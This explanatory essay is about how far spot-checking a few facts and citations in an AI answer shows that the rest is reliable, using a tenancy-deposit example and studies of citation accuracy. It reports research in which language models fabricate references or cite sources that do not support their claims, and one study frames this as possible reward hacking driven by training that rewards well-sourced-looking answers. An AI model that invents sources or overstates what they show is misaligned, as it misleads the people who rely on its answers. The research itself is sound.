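# Spot-checking AI answers: what checked citations and facts show about the rest

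## What a spot check is and what it is meant to show

Spot-checking an AI answer means verifying a few parts of it to judge the parts left unverified. AI systems now answer questions about law, medicine and other subjects in more detail than most readers can assess. But anyone can check many of the small facts in such an answer and open the sources it links to. So a reader opens a link or two, looks up a date, and decides from the results whether to trust the rest.

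Spot-checking is older than chatbots. A blogger named Elizabeth coined the term "epistemic spot check" for using it on books. LessWrong, a forum about reasoning, defines the term as fact-checking a sample of a book's claims to gauge whether the author's other claims are correct. In *Epistemic Legibility*, Elizabeth described the original goal as ruling out obviously wrong or badly formed work before spending much time on it, which is more modest than establishing that a book is right.

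### An invented example

In this invented case, a tenant has moved out of a flat, and the landlord has kept the $1,200 deposit to pay for worn carpet and repainting. The tenant asks an AI system whether the landlord may do that. The answer consists of 20 statements and a conclusion that the landlord has lost the right to the money and must return all of it. Six of the statements carry citations: two to sections of a housing statute, two to court decisions, one to a government guide for renters and one to a tenants' association's website. The tenant has no legal training and cannot judge whether the conclusion is right.

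The 20 claims include these: the statute took effect in 2009; a landlord must send an itemised list of deductions within 30 days; the 30 days run from the return of the keys; this landlord's list came 41 days after the return of the keys; and a court held in 2014 that a landlord who misses the deadline forfeits every deduction, even justified ones.

A claim is a statement that is either true or false, so the conclusion and each of the 20 are claims. The 20 are also subclaims, statements within the answer that can be true or false on their own. Some of them are easy-to-check claims, which the tenant can verify quickly and without expertise: the statute's year, the existence of the 2014 decision, and the number of days between two letters. If the tenant verifies three of the 20, the remainder is the other 17 and the conclusion.

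A load-bearing claim is a subclaim whose falsity would overturn the conclusion. The starting point of the 30 days is one example. If the period begins when the landlord receives a forwarding address, and the tenant sent one two weeks after leaving, then the list came on day 27, in time, and the argument for a full refund fails. The statute's year is not load-bearing, because the tenant would get the money back even if the statute dated from 2008. Some load-bearing claims are easy to check (the statute may state the 30-day limit in plain words), but the forfeiture rule is harder. The tenant can easily find the 2014 decision and still not know whether a higher court has since overruled it.

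### Two uses of one check

If the tenant opens the statute and finds the 30-day limit there, that settles what the limit is. This would be true even if the number had come from a neighbour or a bad website, so the tenant needs no opinion about the AI system.

The tenant may also use the same lookup to judge the rest of the answer, reasoning that because it was right about the limit, it is probably right about forfeiture. The text of the statute doesn't support that step, because the limit can be 30 days even if the answer is wrong about forfeiture. The inference needs an extra premise that links the two statements, for instance that one process produced both and is about as reliable on case law as on numbers in a statute.

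Elizabeth acknowledged needing such a premise. *What Comes After Epistemic Spot Checks* (Aceso Under Glass, 2019) describes the method as sampling a book's claims "with the assumption that the sample is representative of the whole". A random draw would go some way towards justifying the assumption. But the tenant has no means of verifying some of the 20 statements, so the sample consists of those that happened to be easy to check.

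It can be hard to tell which claims are easy to check. Elizabeth confirmed in moments that the emperor Valerian died a Persian prisoner. The claim that no one exceeded the size of Roman ships until the 15th century looked just as easy to check, and web searches by Elizabeth and three other people seemed to confirm it. But Chinese ships had passed the Roman size about a century before European ones did, and Elizabeth caught the error only by already knowing enough about medieval China to look there.

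A spot check can also miss what a book leaves out. Elizabeth spot-checked two books on the collapse of the western Roman empire, Kyle Harper's *The Fate of Rome* and Bryan Ward-Perkins's *The Fall of Rome*, and both did almost flawlessly. But they attribute the collapse to very different causes. The word "plague" appears 651 times in Harper's book and six times in Ward-Perkins's, mostly where he dismisses it as a cause. A reader who had checked only one of them would have been reassured about an explanation that the other, equally accurate book hardly discusses.

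A spot check can sometimes refute an answer's conclusion directly, without any inference about the source's reliability. If the tenant opens the statute and finds a limit of 60 days, the conclusion fails even if the other 19 statements are correct, because it depends on the limit. Confirming the 30-day limit would not confirm the forfeiture rule or the starting date, and an error in either could still defeat the conclusion.

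### What makes something a check

In *Knowing and Checking* (2019), Guido Melchior, a philosopher at the University of Graz, distinguishes checking from other procedures that end with someone judging a claim true. On his theory, which he restates in *Précis on Knowing and Checking* (2022), a person has checked that something is true if they deliberately used a method to find out whether it is true, the method suits that question, and the method correctly indicated that it is.

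Most of the theory concerns whether a method is suitable for checking. Melchior's main requirement is sensitivity, which means that the method would not indicate that a statement is true if it were false. Robert Nozick proposed this condition in 1981 as part of a definition of knowledge. It excludes methods whose verdicts are random, always wrong, or the same whatever the facts are. Someone who tosses a coin to find out whether a car's brakes work has not checked the brakes, even if the coin happens to give the right answer. Sensitivity has faced objections as a condition on knowledge, partly because much of what people know by generalising from experience does not meet it. Melchior grants that knowing plausibly does not require sensitivity, but argues that checking does.

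Peter Baumann objected that ordinary speech is looser than this. A chemist looks up a chart, reads that only phosphorus ignites under certain conditions, and tells a colleague "I just checked". Baumann argued that nobody would object to the word, even though the chart would look the same if it were mistaken. Melchior (2023), in *Replies to the Critics of Knowing and Checking*, disputes the details of the example but concedes that the word is ambiguous. Once a method has given the right result, people readily call it a check. Before anyone knows the result, it sounds odd to recommend a method that would come out positive regardless. The tenant does not yet know the result, so the stricter sense is the useful one here.

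How sensitive a check is depends on both the method and the statement being checked. Opening the link to the 2014 decision is a good way to check that the decision exists, since a link to an invented case would normally lead nowhere or to something else. But the page would load whether or not the court ruled as the answer says, so the tenant has to read and understand the decision to check the ruling.

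Asking the AI system whether it is sure doesn't count as a check either. Melchior argues that nobody can check a source's reliability by consulting that source, because the result will be "reliable" whether or not the source is. A check needs another source that would not go wrong in the same circumstances. A second chatbot may have learned from much the same web pages as the one that wrote the answer, and to the extent that the two make the same mistakes, their agreement is not a check.

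Melchior's condition also makes the tenant's extra premise more precise. Verifying the 30-day limit checks the forfeiture rule only if an answer that was wrong about forfeiture would probably have been wrong about the limit too. Melchior allows that checking can involve inference and holds that some generalisations from examples are sensitive while others are not, so the theory alone does not settle whether this check works. That depends on how errors are distributed in AI answers.

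### How the citations got there

What a click can reveal depends partly on how the six citations were produced. A language model can write them from memory, meaning the numerical parameters fixed by its training. It then produces a reference the same way it produces any other string of words. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* that a model working this way cannot point to the passage that supports its answer, even when the answer is right.

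Alternatively, the system runs a search before it writes. In retrieval-augmented generation, software uses the question to find relevant passages in a collection of documents or on the web. The model receives both the question and the passages, so a citation in its answer can lead to a page the system actually fetched. With a research agent, the model decides as it works whether to search, what to search for and how often. *SearchArt* (2026) describes such agents as revising their assumptions, identifying what they still don't know and assembling the evidence into a report.

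Deep research agents cite far more links than systems that run a single query with search. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared ten systems from the generation of GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The single-query systems with search averaged 3 to 24 links per question, while OpenAI's research agent averaged 41 and Google's 113. Even with search, between 3% and 13% of the links, depending on the system, had apparently never existed.

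The tenant often cannot tell whether the model searched for an answer or wrote it from memory. Some systems decide question by question whether to search, and some of those rely on the model's own estimate of what it knows, which Tang and colleagues consider a poor guide. The difference affects what a successful lookup shows. If the model wrote from memory, citing a real court decision with the right name and year shows some accurate recall. If the software allows only links to pages it has just fetched, the cited page was bound to exist, so its existence is hardly evidence about the legal reasoning.

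Web search also leaves some of a model's citing habits unchanged. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) had GPT-5.1 supply citations where human scientists had cited something, in a sample balanced so that a third of the human citations were contrasting, rather than supporting or merely mentioning the cited work. About 11% of the model's citations were contrasting when it cited from memory, and about 10% when it could search the web. If legal answers lean the same way, a tenant could open all six sources, find that they agree, and never learn of the decision that favored the landlord.

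### Outsiders judging experts

In Plato, Socrates asks whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. Alvin Goldman's *Experts* (2001) takes up the modern version, in which two experts disagree and a layperson without the time or ability to become an expert must decide whom to believe. Goldman calls a statement esoteric if the layperson cannot determine whether it is true, and exoteric if the layperson can, immediately or later. Some esoteric statements use vocabulary that outsiders don't understand. Others, like the forfeiture rule, are understandable but still impossible for an outsider to verify.

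Goldman presumes that esoteric statements make up a large part of any expert's argument. I think another obstacle matters even more for AI answers.

Laypeople are also badly placed to judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion. Even if the tenant managed to verify all 20 statements, they still wouldn't know whether those statements together justify a full refund, and they couldn't settle that by looking it up.

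John Hardwig argued that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind. Goldman replies that someone who lacks the expert's reasons may still have reasons to think the expert has good ones. The layperson can look at the experts' performance in debate, the agreement of other experts, credentials, signs of bias, and past record. Goldman thinks past record may be the best of these, and it is the most similar to a spot check.

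Goldman argues that a layperson can score an expert's record even in a field that only experts can judge, because anyone may later be able to check a statement that only experts can judge now. Few people in 2000 could say whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone in Santa Fe will be able to tell on the day. A person who keeps getting such statements right must have some special way of knowing. Luck is an unlikely explanation when there are many possible answers, as when a doctor picks the one drug that works out of tens of thousands.

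Predicting the eclipse took astronomy, because outsiders could not have known the answer at the time. The tenant's lookups are different, because anyone could have found the statute's year, and a system can get it right with no legal skill. Three correct lookups are therefore mostly evidence that the system is good at the sort of thing the tenant could have done alone.

People disagree about whether AI systems are experts. Goldman later argued that algorithms such as Google's search engine are, according to 1000-Word Philosophy's *Expertise* (2018). *Investigating the Impacts of Generative AI on Information Seeking* (2026) accepts that AI systems solve problems somewhat as human searchers do, but denies that this makes them experts. The tenant has the same problem either way, since Goldman's laypeople do not know at the outset whether they are dealing with real experts.

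Some fields are easier for outsiders to judge than others. C. Thi Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, calls a field obvious if an average adult can recognise when its results are successful. For example, anyone can tell that a mechanic has fixed a car that would not start. Sometimes the test applies to a whole profession. Nguyen can barely follow what an aeronautical engineer says, but planes rarely crash, so Nguyen trusts the discipline, and therefore its licences and the engineers who hold them.

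Outsiders have no such test in subtle fields. Nguyen's possible examples include particle physics and abstract expressionist painting. Outsiders still have reason to trust particle physics, because nuclear engineers depend on its results and everyone can see that reactors run. Nguyen calls a field a cognitive island if it has neither its own test nor a link to a field that has one. Morality and aesthetics are the most likely examples, and a complete novice in them has no way to find an expert.

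Obviousness comes in degrees, and tenancy law seems to fall somewhere in the middle. A court eventually orders the landlord to pay or doesn't, which is a public test of a kind, but it comes after the tenant has acted on the answer. Licences don't help either, because they identify people the profession has vetted, and the AI system doesn't hold one. That leaves the claims that are easy to check, such as the year of a statute. Nguyen can treat working reactors as evidence for particle physics because reactors would fail if the physics were badly wrong. But an answer can give the right year for the statute and still get the forfeiture rule wrong, so checking the year is evidence about the rule only if the errors in an answer tend to occur together.

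## Does the cited source exist?

A reader can start checking a citation by finding out whether the source exists. A fabricated reference cites a source that doesn't exist. It usually includes authors, a year, a journal and page numbers, as a real reference does, so a reader has to look it up to tell the difference.

### How a model writes a reference to nothing

A language model writing from memory produces a reference in short pieces, each a likely continuation of the text before it, without consulting a list of publications. The topic makes certain surnames likely, the topic and surnames make certain title words likely, and the title makes certain journals likely. If the training text contained the reference hundreds of times, the likely pieces are usually the correct ones. When a reference appeared there only once or never, each piece may still be plausible, but the pieces may not all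 belong to the same paper.

*Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (Niimi, 2025) examines one such reference. When asked for recent papers on a marketing technique called RFM analysis, GPT-4.1 cited a nonexistent 2010 article titled "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making". Two of the four author names match those on a real paper, "RFM and CLV" comes from the title of another, and the journal is real. The rest of the title, the volume and the page numbers don't match any real source.

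Niimi asked GPT-4.1 for five papers on each of 20 computer-science topics and checked all 100 references by hand. Fifteen were entirely correct, 68 pointed to a real paper but got some details wrong, and 17 matched no paper. Among the real papers, accuracy rose with the number of citations on Google Scholar, which Niimi used as a stand-in for how often a paper appears in training text. Above roughly 1,200 citations, the model reproduced references almost word for word.

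Requests for recent work should produce more fabricated references, because new papers have had less time to accumulate in training text. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten commercial models for references in four fields. Every model fabricated references more often, by 12 to 24 percentage points, when asked for "recent and influential" work than when asked for "seminal and foundational" work.

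Models make up references instead of leaving them out largely because of how they are scored, according to Kalai, Nachum and colleagues in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right is therefore worth a tenth of a point on average, so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

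They also argue that a model would make some errors even if its training text were flawless. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work one out from other facts. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, their analysis predicts that a model that has completed only its first stage of training will get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. The volume and page numbers of an obscure article are similar facts.

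Developers train models to decline to answer when they don't know, with partial success. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a mechanism inside Claude that produces "I don't know" by default. Features that respond to familiar names switch it off, which lets the model answer questions about people like Michael Jordan. But the default can also switch off when the model recognizes a name and knows little else about the person, and the model then makes up a plausible answer. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous one that he did not write.

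Asking a model for sources can make bad citations more common. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions to 12 versions of open models, taken from different stages of training. Some were base models, which have only learned to continue text, and the others had gone through post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant. Naboulsi counted a citation as bad if its source did not exist or did not support the claim. Asking for at least two citations raised the share of post-trained models' answers with a bad citation from 34% to 74%. In base models the share fell from 9% to under 1%, but that doesn't show they were careful, because they rarely cite anything. Naboulsi suspects that training rewards answers that look well sourced, but grants that the post-trained models may just have been following the instruction to cite. Another version of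 the prompt, which told the models that admitting uncertainty was better than guessing, cut the share of answers with any citation from 68% to 32%.

### Invented papers, garbled papers and bad links

The RFM article is entirely fabricated, since no work has that title. More often in Niimi's sample, the paper is real but some of its details are wrong. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026) sorts fabrications into three layers by severity and difficulty of detection, and calls these mixtures of valid and invented details partial hallucinations.

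Models seem to make the most mistakes in author names. Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, had nine models write 108,000 computer-science references from memory. When a prompt asked for 15 references, the models got the author names right in only 3% to 13% of them, depending on the model, and the titles right in 11% to 40%. Accuracy was highest for the first two references in a list and dropped sharply after that, so a reader who checks only the top of a list may overestimate the accuracy of the rest.

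Web search reduces these errors but doesn't remove them. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash with web search, giving them the title and first author of 931 real papers and asking for the full reference. The models got 83.6% of the individual details right, but only 50.9% of the references were entirely correct. Sometimes a single number was wrong, and in other cases the authors, title and venue were all wrong, as if the model had described a different paper.

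Researchers differ on when a reference with errors counts as fabricated. Naboulsi treats a real work cited with the wrong year as real, but a real title paired with another real work's authors as fabricated, because no such work exists. Niimi and several others go mainly by the title, so they would call the second reference a real paper with wrong authors. Published fabrication rates therefore aren't strictly comparable.

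A bad link is a separate problem, because a real source can be cited with a wrong address. The page may have disappeared, or the model may have made up the address. To tell the two apart, Rao and colleagues looked up each broken link in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They called a link stale if the archive had a copy and invented if it didn't. The archive doesn't cover the whole web, so some of the "invented" links may once have worked.

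### How often models fabricate

In the first widely used baseline study, Walters and Wilder (2023) checked 636 references by hand and found that 55% of those from GPT-3.5 and 18% of those from GPT-4 were fabricated.

The broadest recent test is by Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*. They took 69 passages from published biomedical papers in ten fields and removed one reference from each. Fifty of the removed references were fabricated and 19 were real. Twenty-six models from eight developers, released between March 2023 and May 2026, then had to supply the missing reference's title, authors, journal, year and an identifying number without web search. The researchers searched for every title the models gave in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar, and inspected the near matches by hand.

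Of the 24,518 responses, 55.4% gave a title that no index had, and these were counted as fabricated. In 30.9%, the title and identifier led to the same real paper, which counted as verifiable. Another 12.0% gave a real title but no identifier that led to it, and in 1.7% the model declined to give a reference. Fabrication ranged from 10.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4% for Ministral 3B, a small model from the French company Mistral. The five models released in 2026 fabricated less often than the models overall, but still did so in 35.3% of responses. They gave a reference that was correct in every detail in 31.8%, and the remaining third were refusals or real papers with something wrong in the reference.

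Even the verifiable references often had the wrong authors. The journal was right in 97.1% of them and the year in 95.8%, but the author list in only 51.7%. Typically the first author was correct and the rest were invented. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found real papers about equally often (77.6% and 76.6% of the time), but Opus named the authors correctly in 78.7% of those cases and Sonnet in 28.7%.

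Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate in the test, 10.2%, but that is a share of all responses, and it declined 52.1% of the time. Of the references it gave, 21.3% were fabricated. The 10.2% figure might matter to someone choosing a model, since it is the chance that a request ends in an invented reference. A reader who already has a reference needs the 21.3% figure, because refusals produce no reference to check. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better by that measure, at about 13%, since it hardly ever declined. Topaz and colleagues caution that the models did not all answer the same number of prompts, so the comparisons are only descriptive.

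Those models were writing from memory. Rao and colleagues found lower rates of invented links, from 3% to 13%, but most of their systems could search the web. Searching more did not reliably reduce invention. The two research agents together invented 10.7% of their links, against 4.8% for the eight simpler systems, and Google's agent accounts for most of the difference. About 10% of the OpenAI agent's links failed, but most of those were stale, which suggests that it had drawn on real pages. When the researchers gave three newer models a tool for testing links and let them correct their answers, broken links fell below 1% in all three. If every link in an answer opens, the reason may therefore be that the model tested them with a tool.

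Fabricated references also appear in papers that people publish under their own names. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and from PubMed Central, an archive of journal articles. They measured the share of titles that they could not match to any record, treated the share from before language models were widely used as the normal rate of matching errors, and attributed the excess to AI. They did not try to decide which individual references were fake.

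By August 2025 the excess ranged from 0.21% of references on bioRxiv to 1.91% on SSRN, and totaled roughly 12,700 references a month across the four collections. Assuming the trend continued to December, Zhao and colleagues estimated 146,932 invented citations for 2025. This estimate is probably too low, because they counted only nonexistent titles and ignored wrong authors and years.

An excess of under 2% is compatible with the 55% in the biomedical test. The audit covers all the references in a paper, including those the authors found themselves, and some authors will have removed fabricated references before submitting. Someone reading a chatbot's answer sees the references before anyone has removed the fabricated ones.

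### Looking a reference up

A person can check one reference without special software:

1. **Follow the identifier, if there is one.** Many papers have a DOI, a permanent code that leads to the publisher's page, and biomedical papers have a PubMed number. The title that comes up must match the one in the answer. Topaz and colleagues found the exact title of a real heart study paired with the PubMed number of a paper on orthodontics.
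2. **Search for the exact title in quotation marks.** A good result is the work itself, or a publisher's or library's record of it. A bare entry in Google Scholar is not enough, because Scholar also lists works that it knows only from other papers' reference lists. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of such entries with no real publication behind them.
3. **Look at the author's own list of works.** A real name proves little by itself, since fabricated references often borrow one. When Zhao and colleagues could match the authors of unmatched references to real people, those people tended to be unusually prolific. Their publication lists will lack the invented title.
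4. **Go to the place the reference gives.** If the title still doesn't turn up, open that volume of the journal and see what is on those pages. Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026), in *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, used this as their last resort, and sometimes found an unrelated paper by other people.

Finding the full text of a cited source doesn't prove that the source is genuine. Bienz and colleagues traced one citation in a conference paper to a document on ResearchGate, a site where anyone can upload papers. The document had empty figures and bullet points instead of paragraphs, and someone had uploaded it on the day the citing paper was due.

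Agreement between chatbots is better evidence that a source exists than it is for most other claims, because models tend to invent different references. In Naser's data, 95.6% of works cited by three or more models were real. Searching for the title is still quicker than asking three models, and it lets you see the source itself.

### False alarms

A source may exist even if a search doesn't find it. Naser had another model search the web for 75 references that an automated search had classed as fabricated, and eight turned out to be real. Zhao and colleagues needed their baseline for the same reason, since some references went unmatched even before chatbots could have invented them.

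Often the source is real but the database lacks it. Chen and colleagues found new papers that the index had not yet added, and preprints that it listed only in their published form. Bienz and colleagues had to search by hand for some computing conference papers because databases store them inconsistently. Books from small publishers, government reports and articles in other languages are also easy to miss. Academic indexes are the wrong place to look for court decisions. Naboulsi checked US decisions in CourtListener, a free database of case law, and recorded a missing case as unverifiable rather than fabricated. The study left out state courts because CourtListener has only some of their unreported decisions, the kind a tenancy dispute is likely to depend on.

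In other cases the paper exists but its title has been copied wrongly. A person may drop a subtitle, and a model may rephrase the whole title while keeping the authors and the journal. Searching for the first author's surname and two or three distinctive words will usually find the paper when the exact title doesn't. In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Hua and Barbre (2026) separated invented references from ordinary mistakes by looking for verifiably false information, such as impossible page ranges. They confirmed 3 invented references at one computing education conference in 2025 and 17 in 2026.

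Link checks also produce false alarms, mostly when software does the checking, because many publishers block automated visitors. When Rao and colleagues opened a sample of the blocked pages in a real browser, 99.7% were live. A person who clicks the link will usually see the page, or at least a paywall with the title on it.

A thorough search by hand gives far fewer false alarms than an automated one. Bienz and colleagues went through the 2021 proceedings of four computing conferences and found misspelled names and missing authors, but they could trace every title. In the 2025 proceedings of the same conferences, 38 citations had titles that did not exist where the references placed them, and some of those titles were rephrasings of real ones. People make plenty of mistakes in references, but before chatbots they very rarely cited a paper that didn't exist. If all four steps turn up nothing,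 fabrication is by far the most likely explanation.

### What remains of the sentence

A real paper may still support a sentence whose reference is garbled. The reader can find that paper and then check separately whether it supports the claim. If a link no longer works, the Wayback Machine may have a copy of the page.

An invented source gives a claim no support, but the claim may still be true. Nineteen of the passages in the biomedical test had a real reference behind them, and a model that fabricates 98.4% of the time will attach invented references to passages like those as often as to any others. An invented reference may be slight evidence against the claim, because models tend to reproduce much-cited papers correctly, so the invention may mean that no well-known paper makes the point. But true statements often have only obscure sources, and a model can miss a famous paper.

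Suppose the tenant searches the court's website and CourtListener for the 2014 decision on forfeiture and finds no such case. Whatever that suggests about the other 19 statements, the forfeiture rule now has no more support than if the answer had cited nothing. The rule might still be in the statute or in another court's decision. The full refund depends on it, so the tenant needs to find one of those sources before writing to the landlord.

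## Does the source say what the answer claims?

Even if the tenant finds the 2014 decision on the court's website, the decision may not support the sentence about forfeiture. A system can cite a real source for something the source doesn't contain, which is called an unsupported citation.

A citation can pass or fail at four grades. Take the sentence "A landlord who misses the 30-day deadline forfeits every deduction, even justified ones", with the 2014 decision as its only source:

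1. The link opens. The tenant clicks and gets the decision instead of an error page.
2. The source is on the topic. The decision concerns a landlord who sent the list of deductions late.
3. The source supports the claim. The court held that a late landlord loses every deduction, including the justified ones.
4. The system used the source. The model took the rule from the decision, and did not write it from memory and then add a decision that agreed.

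Opening a citation takes seconds, and a glance at the first page is usually enough to tell whether the source is on topic. Checking whether it supports the claim takes careful reading. Neither the answer nor the decision shows whether the system used the source.

A source may also support only part of a claim. Perhaps the court disallowed a charge for worn carpet and never considered the cleaning costs, which both sides accepted as justified. The decision then doesn't support the words "even justified ones". Or the court may have applied the rule only to landlords who miss the deadline deliberately, in which case an answer that omits this condition wrongly extends the rule to all landlords. The decision may even contain the answer's exact words, but in a paragraph where the judge summarizes what the tenant's lawyer argued. The answer has then presented one side's opinion as the law, and a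 tenant who searches the page for "forfeits" will think the citation is fine.

Human authors make these mistakes too. Mogull (2017), in *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles*, describes a paper that said blood levels of retinol, a form of vitamin A, had no association with later cancer. The source it cited had found no association with breast cancer.

*CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for AI research reports, instructs its AI judge to count a source that backs only part of a claim as partial support, and to preserve every condition, date and qualification. The judge scores the citation separately from the truth of the claim, so a second source that confirms the claim does not improve a bad citation's score.

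### How often AI citations support their claims

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, measured the first three grades for 14 models. They had each model work as a research agent on 130 questions from two existing benchmarks and write reports with citations in the text. A program then split the reports into sentences and paired each sentence with its source. If a citation came at the end of a passage, the program applied it to all the uncited sentences before it.

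Each pair faced three pass/fail tests. First, software had to retrieve the linked page, so a dead address, a timeout or a paywall counted as a failure. Second, an AI judge decided whether the page was on the same topic as the sentence. Third, an AI judge compared the facts, numbers and dates in the sentence with the page. The sentence passed if the page supported them or was consistent with them, and failed if the page contradicted or lacked them or if the judge was uncertain. The researchers calibrated the third test by reviewing 50 to 100 of the judge's decisions by hand.

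For the 11 commercial models, more than 94% of links worked and more than 80% of pages were on the topic, but only 39% to 77% of the sentences had support. These are seven of the 11:

| Model | Link opens | On the topic | Supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
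| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Checking whether links work reveals little about whether the sources support the claims. GPT-5.4 did slightly better than Claude Opus 4.5 on working links, but GPT-5.4's citations supported the claim much less often. The three open models did worse still. They produced a report with citations for only 17% to 40% of the questions, and the sources supported between 24% and 51% of their cited sentences.

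Onweller and colleagues also varied how much two of the models could search, from 2 tool calls (single actions such as a web search) to 150. For GPT-5.4, the share of supported sentences fell from 79% at 2 calls to 46% at 10 and 17% at 150. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 80% at 2 calls to 58% at 150. The shares of links that worked and pages that were on topic stayed above 92% at every depth. The scores at 2 calls probably rest on very few citations, since an agent that has barely searched has little to cite, but support kept falling after that. The researchers attribute the drop to information overload, in which a model with many pages to combine can still pick relevant ones but mixes up which page contained which fact. The experiment did not test this directly, and longer reports may also contain more ambitious claims, which are harder to support.

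The percentages are less certain than they look. In the topic test, the judge saw only the first 5,000 characters of each page, or about 800 words. The paper doesn't say whether the same cut applied to the support test. If it did, a correctly cited claim whose evidence was on the tenth page of a long report would have failed, and this may have happened more often in the deeper searches if they turned up more long documents. Applying one citation to several earlier sentences could also lower the scores, because the model may have meant it only for the last sentence. The published success rates, such as 83.3% and 96.7%, match whole numbers of questions out of 30 but not out of 130, so each model may have answered only about 30 of the questions.

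The AI judge is a further source of error. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein, 2026) compared eight automatic scorers with human judgments of whether evidence supports a sentence. No scorer was close to the best on every set of answers. One that led on short factual claims did no better than chance on a set of long answers. Prompting a large language model to act as judge, as Onweller and colleagues did, avoided such failures but was not always the best method. These problems could change the support rates considerably, but they are unlikely to explain the whole gap between the share of pages that are on topic and the share that support the claim.

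Human graders found much better support for at least one system. *DealsFlow* (2026) tested a tool that writes reports on startups for venture capital investors and is designed to tie its claims to evidence. Two reviewers independently rated all 240 cited claims in 20 reports and found 84.2% fully supported and 93.3% at least partly supported. Even so, 14 of the 20 reports needed correcting, and the most common correction was to qualify a claim that was overstated or only partly supported.

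As with invented references, a claim without support may still be true. Oumi, an AI startup, examined the AI Overviews that Google shows above its search results and found them accurate about nine times in ten. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, accuracy improved when Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3, but the share of correct answers whose links did not fully support them rose from 37% to 56%. Most of the answers without full support were still right.

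### How often people misquote their sources

Cited claims in medical papers are often wrong too, and researchers have counted the errors since the 1980s. In this literature, a "quotation" is any claim with a reference, whether or not it uses the source's words. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 studies covering about 32,000 quotations and estimated that 16.9% were wrong in some way.

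About half of the errors were major, meaning the source did not support the claim at all. One paper stated that immediate memory is intact in Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, and cited sources that never mentioned the condition. Minor errors do not change the main point, as when a paper reported "42 patients" but the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. The total also includes secondary quotations, where an author cites a review article for a finding that the review took from elsewhere.

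The rate of quotation errors has not improved in 40 years. A journal's prestige explained only about 7.5% of the variation in error rates. Results differ so widely between studies that Baethge and Jergas would expect a new one to find a rate anywhere from 5% to 46%. Mogull, who left out secondary quotations, found a similar overall rate of 14.5%.

The commercial models in *Cited but Not Verified* failed the support test for 23% to 61% of sentences, worse than the human rate of 16.9%, but the two figures were measured differently. Reviewers in the human studies could read the whole source, while the AI judge in *Cited but Not Verified* failed any sentence it was unsure about. The human rate also counts secondary quotations, many of which would pass a simple support test. DealsFlow is a closer comparison because people graded its claims. They found that 15.8% lacked full support, which is about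 the human rate, though this result comes from one specialized tool.

Baethge and Jergas advise readers to spot-check quotations in medical papers. They suspect that their estimate of quotation errors may be among the last that AI has hardly affected. If human authors get one claim in six wrong, a single unsupported citation in an AI answer is weak evidence that the answer is worse than an ordinary journal article.

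### Where the mistakes enter

Many research agents consist of several AI components that work in sequence. Typically a searcher summarizes web pages, a researcher turns the summaries into notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compares this process to a game of telephone and traces citation errors through three open-source systems: Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit.

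The researchers began with sentences in the final report that needed a citation but had none that supported them. An AI judge compared each sentence with everything the orchestrator had received. If the orchestrator had introduced an error, the judge stopped there. Otherwise it repeated the comparison for the component that had supplied the text. People also classified 50 sentences by the same scheme, and the judge agreed with them on 76%.

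In AI-Q, the orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors in the final report. About 30% of the orchestrator's errors were statements that nothing in its input fully supported. The rest were citation mistakes, in which it relied on an uncited note, left the citation off, or cited only some of the sources the sentence needed. In these cases the claim matched something in the notes, but a reader could not trace it back through the citations.

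The method probably attributes too many errors to the orchestrator. It traces each error backward from the last component and stops at the first fault it finds, so it misses any earlier mistake in the same sentence. AI-Q's researcher component made mistakes in 70.8% of the sentences sampled from its notes, but the method attributed only 14.8% of the errors in the final report to it. Part of the difference also arises because the orchestrator doesn't use every note.

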